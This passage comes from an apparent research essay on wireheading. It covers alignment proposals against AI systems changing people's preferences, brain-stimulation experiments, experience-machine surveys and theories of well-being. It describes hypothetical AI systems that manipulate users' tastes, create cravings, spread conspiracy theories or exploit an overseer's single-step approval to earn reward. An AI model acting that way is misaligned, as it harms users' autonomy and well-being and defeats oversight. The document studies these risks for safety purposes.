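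*MONA* (2025) combines approval with one-step planning. The system scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and it optimises only that sum. It therefore gains nothing from a long plan whose purpose the overseer can't see. If the overseer doesn't approve of converting Bob, the system gets no credit for the first conspiracy theory from his later enthusiasm. The system also gives up any good plan that the overseer fails to recognise, and it can still exploit mistakes in a single judgement. An overseer already changed by earlier conversations may sincerely approve of the next step.

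### Being uncertain about what people want

In an assistance game, the machine tries to satisfy a person's real preferences without knowing what they are. It treats her choices, words and corrections only as evidence of those preferences. If it makes her smile by drugging her, it has changed the evidence but not the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version of this game in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

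Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions similar to those behind their other results, such a machine's only incentive to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds game, it goes straight to the user to find out what she wants. This is an improvement on a machine that maximises ratings, but seeking better evidence can also cause harm. They give the example of a machine that forcefully interrogates people about their preferences.

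Making a machine uncertain about what people want does not by itself prevent tampering. The machine also needs a correct account of how its actions affect the evidence of what they want, and designers have to supply that account because the machine can't learn it from behaviour alone. The usual model assumes that a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility to that person and β measures how reliably they choose better options. This model does not describe someone the machine has drugged.

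Suppose a machine assigns a 10% probability to a man wanting heroin. It assumes that people seek heroin 90% of the time if they want it and 10% of the time if they don't. If someone injects him and he then seeks the drug, the machine raises its estimate to 50%. If he seeks it again, the estimate rises to 90%. A machine that accounted for injections making nearly everyone seek heroin would have stayed at about 10%. As in the heroin model, the first machine treats a craving as evidence of what the man wants, and it will now supply the drug with some confidence.

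The same error can make the machine ignore correction, because it learns nothing from a protest that its model wrongly treats as uninformative. Assistance games also work best when a person has one fixed set of preferences to discover. When those preferences change, the designers must again decide which preferences the machine should be uncertain about.

### Cutting the path, or capping the change

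*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general way to remove a system's incentive to raise its score by changing people's tastes. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, as political beliefs may be. The system predicts how the delicate part would develop under some default behaviour, and scores its actions as if that had happened. It therefore gets no credit for effects that work by changing people's tastes, but still gets credit for its other effects.

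In their small example, an ice cream is melting. Taking the long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way, because its objective removes the incentive to cause the fall but still lets the agent benefit from an accident.

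Farquhar and colleagues then tried the method on simulated news readers whose interest in a topic grows whenever they see it. Compared with ordinary training, it slowed the drift in readers' tastes with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But the drift continued, since even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated topics more often.

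So the method removes the incentive that worried Stuart Russell, for an algorithm to change people so that their clicks become more predictable. It doesn't stop changes that happen as a side effect of good service. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it, and nobody has a general way to prove that. The calculation is also difficult, because over more than one step, designers can't learn from experiments alone what a reader would have clicked on if she had seen these articles but had the tastes that other articles would have given her. They need a simulator or strong assumptions.

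A cap on influence would cover side effects too, because it limits how much people change regardless of why. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran compare a user's preferences under the system's policy π with her preferences under a baseline policy π₀. The difference at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where θ_t stands for her preferences at that time, E is the average over everything that might happen, and d is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

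Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t.

The budget B limits the total. A shift of one unit that lasts 100 steps uses 100 units of it, while a shift of 10 units that wears off after 5 steps uses 50, so the rule restricts small lasting changes more than brief large ones. That seems sensible if the worry is slow drift.

The limit δ_max controls distance from the baseline, although it is meant to control speed, so a system could move someone the whole permitted distance in one step. Limiting speed would require restricting how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The rule also uses averages, so a system that was equally likely to push a user towards either political extreme might leave her average position unchanged and use none of its budget.

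Kanwal and Tran don't specify B, δ_max, the distance measure or the baseline, and present the framework as a starting point for research. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose preferences are already harmful, as in addiction. With that baseline, helping an addict lose the craving would use up the budget just as creating the craving would.

Another of their constraints distinguishes Bob from Diana better because it uses information that isn't in either person's scores. It forbids a system from making the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. Spreading conspiracy theories breaks this rule, but nudging someone to go running does not. The rule would not catch a system that turned someone into a compulsive gambler who knew the odds.

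### Targets other than satisfaction

The designers' other option is to stop treating what people choose or approve of as the target. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which aims at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. Philosophers had already developed the related idea of an ideal observer, who judges calmly and with full information. If the idealised person would reject cravings created by a machine, a machine with such a target would have no reason to create them. A drugged person's enthusiasm would also not count in favour of the drug.

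Carroll and colleagues treat these proposals as cases of privileged reward, in which one set of preferences is used to evaluate everything. The main difficulty is that nobody can consult the idealised person. Roderick Firth, a philosopher who used the idea, thought an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Developers would therefore have to train on the judgements of real people or on the machine's own estimates. If a machine tells someone that she would welcome a change after enough reflection, she can't check the claim, and her objection today doesn't disprove it. A machine that was honest but mistaken could use this reasoning to override almost anyone. Derek's case also illustrates how pursuing one privileged set of preferences can change a person so much that he no longer shares them.

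In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose abandoning preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. We already judge professionals this way. A doctor who supplies heroin to an addict has done wrong even if the patient keeps coming back and rates the clinic highly.

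This rejects premise 1 of the wireheading argument, because the system no longer maximises apparent satisfaction. It also helps with Bob and Diana, since a trainer's job includes nudging a reluctant client, while a news service's job doesn't include spreading conspiracy theories. But the norms are much less settled for an assistant that acts as tutor, friend and shop in one conversation. Developers have begun to publish rules for their assistants, though negotiating them with everyone affected would take far more work. Developers also have to turn any norm into a training signal. If users judge whether the assistant kept to its role, it can again gain by influencing them.

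### Which changes are legitimate

Each of these proposals needs a judgement about which changes in a person are acceptable, and none derives that judgement from the person's preferences. Nora Ammann (2024) calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Ruling out all change would not solve it, because people hire teachers and therapists partly to be changed by them.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a similar question for people making their own decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He argues that someone whose values will change should use a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. With equal weights, leaving Bob alone scores −45 per step (the average of 10 and −100) and showing him conspiracy theories scores 0 (the average of −100 and 100), so the conspiracy theories win. Leaving him alone wins only if the original Bob gets more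 than about 65% of the weight, and we can't work out from Bob's scores whether he should. Bob might reasonably choose the weights for himself, but it is harder to justify leaving that choice to a machine that can create one of the two Bobs.

Consent is a natural test. If Diana installed the trainer because she wanted to become someone who exercises, her irritation at a particular nudge matters less. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such a wish directly, because its reward functions score events, not changes from one reward function to another, and they suggest extending it to do so. But people can't always consent in advance to a change they don't yet understand, as when a child learns to love reading. Approval afterwards is no better a test, because Bob also approves of his conversion.

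Many people would instead judge the change by how it came about, especially whether the person understood what was happening, could have resisted, and changed her mind for reasons. This standard rules out forced injections and hidden nudges but allows ordinary teaching. It is less clear how it applies to a superintelligence that gives people only true facts and good arguments. There are far more of these than anyone has time to hear, so a system that chose which ones a person heard, and in what order, might be able to lead her to any of several quite different sets of values.

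## Brain-stimulation experiments on animals and people

Experiments with electrodes are the most direct evidence for premise 2, that a system could influence what registers as satisfaction. An electrode in the right part of a rat's brain can have it pressing a pedal within a minute or two, much faster than a careful selection of true facts, which might change a person's values over several years. The experiments also suggest that what registers as satisfaction may not be pleasure.

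### Rats at the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident in 1953. Shizgal, in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, recounts that an electrode missed its target in a rat's brainstem and ended up near the base of the forebrain. The rat kept returning to where it had last received current. Olds then taught it to press a lever that switched the current on, and the rat pressed it tirelessly.

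In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner tested 15 rats, each with an electrode at one site. They counted the 30-second intervals in which each rat responded. The table shows these as percentages of all intervals with the current on and off, taken from SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

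| Electrode site | Rats | Current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed the lever in most intervals and largely stopped once the current was off. The two with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed only when the current was off, which suggests they disliked the stimulation. Most other sites had a single rat each, so the results give only a rough map.

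*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed for electrical stimulation at different brain sites. Rats that got nothing for pressing settled at about five presses an hour or fewer. With electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, they often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and at one site in the midbrain the rate reached 7,000. Near the front of the forebrain, the rate was about 200 an hour. In an early sample of 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 sites, avoided it at 11 and did neither at 29.

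Olds considered whether a rat in a small box might press out of compulsion rather than to get the current. So he made rats run through a maze to reach it. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current to prompt them, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats seeking the current endured far more pain than rats seeking food after 24 hours without it.

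### The rats that starved

*Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) reported that some rats pressed a lever for brain stimulation until they starved. Popular accounts often say that a rat with an electrode will do this, but the conditions in the experiment were unusual. The rats were already short of food, and the current was strong. They could eat only for a limited time each day, in the chamber with the stimulation lever, so pressing it took time away from their only meal.

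A rat may choose brain stimulation over food when it has only a short time for both. The experiment doesn't show that a rat would starve if food were always within reach. Olds tested rats for an hour a day, and they kept pressing the lever at the same rate for months, so they must have been eating between sessions.

The electrode's position also affects how much a rat stimulates itself. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times whether it had the lever for an hour a day or for 24 hours, apparently because that was enough to satisfy it.

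### People with electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began stimulating patients' brains in the 1950s as a treatment for schizophrenia. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, patients felt pleasure, but the treatment did not work well, and complications such as infections and seizures were common at first.

In 1963 Heath's group reported letting a 35-year-old male patient stimulate his own brain. He had electrodes in eight brain structures, and a lever and a button that each activated one electrode. The researchers kept changing which electrode each control activated, and how strongly. In *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) point out that the researchers described him as "clearly nonnormal" and never said that he had consented or understood the purpose. Koivuniemi and Otto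 class the experiment as mind control, which they define as deliberately changing someone's behaviour by brain stimulation without consent.

Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and suicidal depression. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), he consented to the 1972 study, in which Heath tested whether pleasurable stimulation would encourage him to have sex with a female prostitute. B-19 said that the current gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, and he protested whenever staff took the stimulator away. His account is limited evidence because it comes from one very unhappy man speaking to the doctor who was trying to change his sexual orientation. His protests also suggest more strongly that he wanted the current than that he enjoyed it.

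*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most informative case, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus. Her doctors implanted it to treat chronic pain, but she found that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Several times she begged her family to limit her access, then demanded the stimulator back soon afterward.

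Her use of the dial and her pleas to her family point to opposite preferences, as do the actions of the addict who keeps buying heroin and asks a doctor for help. Over two years of compulsive use, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, and became almost completely inactive. During stimulation she also had weakness and loss of feeling on her left side. Portenoy and his co-authors conclude that people can become addicted to brain stimulation. One patient is enough to show that this is possible, but not how often it happens, and relief from pain may have been part of the attraction.

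Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 report on a man with an implant for Parkinson's disease. He grew fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching the implant off and on.

In other cases someone else controlled the current. The physiologist José Delgado and his colleagues stimulated the caudate nucleus of a reserved patient with epilepsy. Within 30 seconds he became friendly and talkative. He joked and sang loudly for about two minutes, and stayed euphoric for about ten. The researchers got the same increase in friendliness in three sessions. Koivuniemi and Otto accept that the effect was accidental the first time, but object that by the later sessions the researchers knew what would happen and had no recorded consent to change his mood.

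Surgeons now use such effects to guide deep brain stimulation, in which a battery-powered implant sends current to electrodes in the brain. The patient is often awake while surgeons test the electrodes, and one of the signs they look for is a reflexive smile, though it doesn't prove that the patient feels happy.

A few patients lost a desire or compulsion unrelated to the condition being treated, instead of gaining a pleasure. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man whose implant did nothing for his anxiety but greatly reduced his dependence on alcohol. A woman with an implant for depression kept relapsing, but her symptoms of anorexia stopped. Of the cases here, these come closest to replacing a person's desires. Both changes were welcome but unplanned, and each happened to a single patient who had other reasons to change.

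### Wanting and liking

In a 1956 article, Olds used the term "pleasure centers" for the brain sites that rats worked to stimulate. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the evidence for a different reading, that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems. In their theory, the chemical messenger dopamine drives wanting but doesn't produce the pleasure of getting what one wants.

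To test this, researchers needed a measure of liking that didn't depend on effort. Babies, monkeys and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If an experimenter runs sugar water straight into a rat's mouth, the rat doesn't have to want it or do anything to get it, and its expressions give some idea of whether it likes the taste.

Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that matter most for reward. The rats never ate, drank or pursued anything of their own accord. But they still made normal expressions of liking when sugar water reached their mouths, and they could learn to dislike a taste. Rats with increased dopamine activity pursued and ate more food without showing any more liking for it.

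*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that electrical stimulation caused to eat also pressed a lever at a high rate to stimulate itself. Yet Shizgal notes that stimulating sites like these doesn't strengthen expressions of liking, and may weaken them.

Experiments with people give similar results. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else, even if they are apathetic about getting them. Drugs and diets that reduce dopamine make people want rewards less but don't reduce how much they say they like them. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They insisted that both buttons gave them a placebo and that they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the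 cocaine button more. An assistant that counted presses would have recorded a preference for cocaine that the users couldn't feel and denied preferring.

The separation between wanting and liking can be disputed. Rats lick their lips in response to taste, so a rat might enjoy the current without licking its lips. Heath's patients reported pleasure, although some researchers question how to interpret what they said. An electrode also excites many kinds of nerve cell at once, so it could produce craving and pleasure together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats splits between wanting and liking as exceptions that mostly arise when drugs or other artificial means interfere with dopamine. On this view, the two usually go together in ordinary life, but a machine that stimulated people's brains would interfere in just this way.

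A rival theory explains the lever-pressing without either pleasure or craving. Dopamine cells fire in a burst when something turns out better than expected, and the brain then raises its estimate of whatever led to it. If the current triggers the same burst, the rat raises its estimate of the lever's value with every press. Shizgal calls the rat in this theory "the victim of a hallucination of value". This closely resembles a machine tampering with its own reward signal. But in its simplest form, the theory predicts that a weak current would eventually seem as valuable as a strong one, and experienced rats keep choosing the strong one.

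### The small sites that raise liking

Researchers can increase liking only at a few small sites, called hedonic hotspots. One is in the nucleus accumbens, a structure at the base of the forebrain, and measures about a cubic millimetre in rats. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that rats showed three times as many expressions of liking for sugar after researchers injected an opioid drug there. The same drug injected into the surrounding region made rats eat two to eight times as much as usual, but it didn't increase liking, and in one area it reduced it.

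Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot nearby. In 13 rats, each of three drugs raised expressions of liking for weak sugar water to between 173% and 198% of normal. When the researchers injected the opioid drug a millimetre or two to the side, in other rats, these expressions fell to 61% of normal. None of the drugs produced the expressions before the sugar water arrived, so the drugs seemed to amplify pleasure rather than create it.

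Opioids seem to matter for human pleasure too. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave people naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of money. It also reduced activity in several reward-related brain areas when the reward appeared, but not while people waited for it.

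*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain circuits for liking as small and fragile and those for wanting as large and robust, and suggests that this difference may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. The difference would also make craving easier for a machine to produce than pleasure.

### What a machine that counted presses would choose

A rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation reveals a preference that is well-behaved by an economist's standards. Shizgal reports that electrical stimulation of one major reward pathway substitutes for food and water as well as more food and water would. An observer could not tell from these choices that the rat might not be enjoying itself.

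Suppose a machine's reward is the number of times a rat presses, and it can choose where to put the electrode. At the rates Olds recorded, the hypothalamic rat would press about 48,000 times in 24 hours and the septal rat about 1,000, so the machine would choose the hypothalamus. It would make the same choice even if the septal rat enjoyed every press and the hypothalamic rat enjoyed none, because a rat that can have enough of something eventually stops pressing for it. A contented user earned the fewest points under Tab's scoring rule for the same reason.

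A machine that aimed at pleasure itself would need a different method, because strong current in the hypothalamus might produce very little pleasure. The hotspot experiments suggest that the machine should supply pleasant experiences and then amplify them, which is close to the "pleasure gloss" in Muehlhauser and Helm's argument. The results so far are for rats tasting sugar, and nobody knows whether the same method could make lying on the ground delightful.

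Such a machine would also have to measure pleasure. Smiles are an unreliable measure because electrical stimulation of the brain can produce them directly. Self-reports are unreliable too, because a person who badly wants the stimulation to continue has a reason to give whatever answer will keep it on. Counting how often people ask for more would again measure wanting rather than pleasure. The same problem applies to software, and a trial with chatbot users has measured wanting and liking separately.

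### How long the effects last

Rats show little sign of becoming tolerant to the current. Some pressed steadily for months, and Olds describes one whose septal electrode gave the same results every day for eight months. This is evidence of how much rats want the current, but nobody measured whether their pleasure, if they had any, faded over that time. The woman with the thalamic implant kept trying to increase the current, which might mean that its effect had weakened or only that a stronger current felt better.

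Most effects of brain stimulation end when the current stops. The septal rats mostly stopped pressing the lever within half an hour, and Delgado's patient returned to his usual reserve within minutes. The theorem about long horizons assumed a single action that changes a person permanently. Electrodes are a poor example of such an action because the machine has to keep supplying the current.

Drugs can have a more nearly permanent effect, because repeated doses make the dopamine system of some people and animals more reactive, and this change can last for months or years after the last dose. Robinson and Berridge think this is why former addicts can feel a sudden strong urge when they see something connected with the drug, even if they no longer expect to enjoy it. In their account, wanting grows and persists, while liking stays the same or declines.

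### How feasible direct stimulation is

Surgeons can already reach the relevant parts of the brain. According to *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation* (Christen and Müller, 2017), more than 130,000 people had received deep brain stimulation over the previous 30 years, most of them for movement disorders. Doctors have also tried it for severe depression, at targets that include the nucleus accumbens and a branch of the medial forebrain bundle, the pathway where rats stimulate themselves most persistently. *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2015) reports that only highly selected patients in clinical studies at a few centres could get this treatment, and that its effect on the brain was far from understood.

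Reaching a target in the brain is easier than predicting what stimulation there will do. Koivuniemi and Otto explain that doctors can't reliably predict how a given current will affect a given patient, so they watch the patient, ask about the effects and adjust the current. Human hotspots would be similarly hard to find. A human brain weighs roughly 700 times as much as a rat's, so if the hotspot in the nucleus accumbens grew in proportion, it would fill most of a cubic centimetre. An electrode could hit something that size, but it would excite every kind of cell there, whereas the rat experiments used drugs that act on particular receptors.

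At the average rate of those 30 years, surgeons would need almost two million years to give everyone alive an implant. A superintelligence could presumably work much faster, and focused ultrasound, which can reach deep parts of the brain through the skull, might eventually produce some of the same effects without surgery. Even so, implanting and maintaining devices in people who are content with their lives would be an expensive way to satisfy them.

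Drugs would be cheaper than brain stimulation, but they don't addict everyone. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of those who receive opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. A person's vulnerability to addiction depends on genes, hormones, past stress and the setting in which they take the drug. A machine that gave people heroin to create dependable customers would therefore fail with most of those who tried it once, unless it had enough information to select vulnerable people.

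## Whether people would choose engineered pleasure, and whether it would be good for them

If most people would volunteer for engineered pleasure, a machine would not have to search for vulnerable people. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether most people would, and since 2010 a few have run surveys on the question.

### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can give anyone any experience by stimulating the brain. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached, but while inside she doesn't know this and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next two. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her outside. In a second version, from 1989, she plugs in for life.

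Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just to experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world other people have made. He concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. If that something is also good for us, it refutes hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it.

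Nozick then imagined machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine turns people into the sort of person they want to be, and a result machine produces whatever results they would have produced in the world. These disturbed him too, because he thought they live people's lives for them. A superintelligent assistant that wrote its owner's novel and gave her a novelist's temperament would combine the two.

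### What people choose in surveys

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. In his version, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard told some students that in real life they were in a maximum security prison, told others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and told a third group nothing about their real lives.

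De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013) agrees in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, and cites evidence that people value a possible gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% accepted an offer to swap.

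In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to write a version of the thought experiment that favours neither reality nor the machine. A stranger called Boris learns that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose to live permanently in the machine or in reality. Weijers asked students which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland asked the same question about a Boris who would be equally happy either way.

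The table shows how many people chose the machine in these surveys and three others. Two of the others come from *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), and the third is a 2020 survey of philosophers (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*).

| Choice | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Enter Nozick's machine | 1,642 philosophers | 13% |
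| Stay in a machine, with prison outside | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in a machine, with riches outside | 24 students | 50% |
| Stay in a machine, with an unknown life outside | 24 students | 46% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | about 80 students | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online workers | 10% |
| Enter a machine oneself | 140 online workers | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered their own machines | 101 online workers | 68% |

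De Brigard's groups are too small to show whether riches or an unknown life is more attractive, since the results for the two differ by one student. But status quo bias cannot explain all the answers, because about half of these students would have left the only life they knew. His machine also offered an ordinary life rather than a blissful one, so the answers show little about how much reality people would give up for pleasure.

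Weijers's surveys better isolate the effect of the status quo. The share of students who chose the machine rose from 16% to 55% over three changes to the scenario. Removing distractions from Nozick's story added 16 percentage points, and choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12. Only the last change, in which the stranger, Boris, has already spent half his life in a machine, was specifically about the status quo, and it added about 12 points. Even then, 45% of the students chose reality for Boris, although he had had nearly all his worst experiences there.

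Rowland's result shows that people prefer reality when they give up nothing for it, but not how strongly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that even someone who is nearly certain that only pleasure matters should choose the real life, in case reality has some value too. It also objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that both lives are equally good. The second objection is weaker, because Rowland asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality thought it made no difference.

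Much of what people value in reality seems to be other people. Acceptance rose by 26 points when family and friends had already entered their own machines, although both groups were told to ignore the effects on others. If people chose the same way in real life, each person who plugged in would give those left behind less reason to stay out.

Some answers rest on misreadings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey rejected part of the story, such as by worrying that the machine might break. Guido Löhr found similar mistakes, or invented details, in the answers of 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did. One philosopher could not ignore "my husband and son", although Nozick had said that others could plug in too. Philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent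 across versions of the story than other people's.

### False experiences, bare pleasure and new desires

The scenarios in all these surveys involve rich experiences of a false world. A machine with the goal of making people register as satisfied might instead offer bare pleasure or give them new desires, and people may feel quite differently about those.

Two studies asked about options closer to pure pleasure. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would accept a short version of Nozick's offer, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant feelings. The pill changes how people feel about the world without changing what they perceive, so taking it doesn't mean giving up reality. Kelly Inglis asked students in China about a future in which every conscious being is plugged into a machine that provides a constant high like heroin's, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% called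 this a good future that we should want to achieve. Inglis asked about everyone's future rather than a personal choice, so moral disapproval or disgust may explain part of the difference.

None of the surveys covered new desires. The nearest thing is the Brand-New Life, a thought experiment Heathwood describes in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. A billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city you find unappealing, with friends and a career that don't interest you. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You will then get far more of what you want than you would have at home. Heathwood suspects that very few people who are attached to their lives would even consider the offer.

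A particular experience is harder to provide than Nozick's story suggests. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) gives the example of a person asking a future device to recreate the first bite of a cake they ate at age four. Their memory of the taste may be inaccurate, and each attempt may change the memory they use to judge the next one. If the device only had to get the person to report a match, it could change their memory instead of recreating the taste.

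### Would a wireheaded population be well off?

What people would choose and what would be good for them are separate questions. Philosophers usually follow Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) in dividing theories of well-being into three kinds. In the survey of philosophers, 13% accepted or leaned towards hedonism, 19% the view that a person's life goes well when their desires are fulfilled, and 53% the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

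If hedonism is correct, a population in permanent bliss would be very well off, and one that craved without enjoyment would gain nothing. But the difference between the two depends on what pleasure is. Parfit doubts that quenching a thirst and knowing that one's child is happy have any feeling in common. He suggests that an experience is pleasant because the person wants it while having it. By that definition, a rat that badly wants electrical stimulation of its brain is enjoying it, even if it shows no sign of liking it. Heathwood notes that Parfit later preferred a definition based on liking, which fits the brain-stimulation experiments better.

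Desire theories seem to explain easily why Nozick's machine would be bad for most people, since they want to actually do things, such as write a novel, and the machine leaves those desires unfulfilled. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, doubts that the explanation is so easy. For example, a desire theory implies that anyone who cares only about experiences would be better off inside, and most people wouldn't call that a good life.

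New desires are harder for desire theories to handle. Heathwood judges each life by the desires a person would have while living it, so he concludes that the Brand-New Life would be better for him, although he would turn it down. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, because people can have good reasons to choose something other than what is best for themselves. Judging both lives by the person's actual desires would favour staying at home, but it also implies that someone with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine would gain nothing from it, even if she would love it. And once someone accepted the billionaire's offer, the new desires would become their actual ones, so the theory would then rank the new life above the old one.

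The third kind of theory is the least favourable to wireheading. Parfit suggests that knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent may be good for people, and that deception and manipulation may be bad for them. On such a view, a slow change in someone's tastes could harm her even if she never noticed it and was happy with the result. Parfit also describes a combined view, in which what is good for a person is doing worthwhile things while strongly wanting to do them. Lying on the ground in bliss would then be worth little or nothing, but so would a life of achievement without pleasure. The difficulty with these views is that someone has to decide what is worthwhile, and a machine that enforced a list of worthwhile things could override people as thoroughly as one that maximised their pleasure.

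### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit also tests whether giving someone a desire and then satisfying it benefits her. In his thought experiment, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of your life, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, so you will satisfy the desire at once. The injection isn't pleasant or painful either, and the rest of your day will go on as it does now.

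Most people would decline the drug, and would regret the addiction if Parfit injected them anyway. But a theory might add up all of a person's desires, counting satisfied ones as gains and unsatisfied ones as losses, according to their strength. If your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5 each day and your morning desire for the drug has a strength of 20, you gain 15 a day, or nearly 5,500 a year. The theory therefore implies that Parfit greatly benefited you by making you an addict, which he finds implausible.

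One repair is to ignore desires that a person would rather not have. Parfit rejects it because it implies that agony is not bad for the person suffering it. She has a very strong desire for the agony to stop, but she would rather not have that desire, so we would have to ignore it.

Parfit's own solution is to count only "global" desires, which are about a person's whole life or about a part of it considered as a whole. Each morning's desire for an injection then doesn't count, but your preference not to be an addict does, and you would have that preference both before the first injection and afterwards. Heathwood objects that the boundary is unclear, since you could also consider a single morning's injection as a whole.

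On the global version, Parfit's addict is worse off because she goes on regretting her addiction. A superintelligence could remove the regret as well. She would then prefer her old life if she kept it and her new life if the superintelligence changed her. Parfit discusses a harmless case of this kind, in which he would be glad of his choice whether he spent the evening at a party or at home with *King Lear*. He suggests that the better evening is the one he would be more strongly glad to have chosen. By that rule, wireheading would be better for people if the superintelligence made them glad enough of it.

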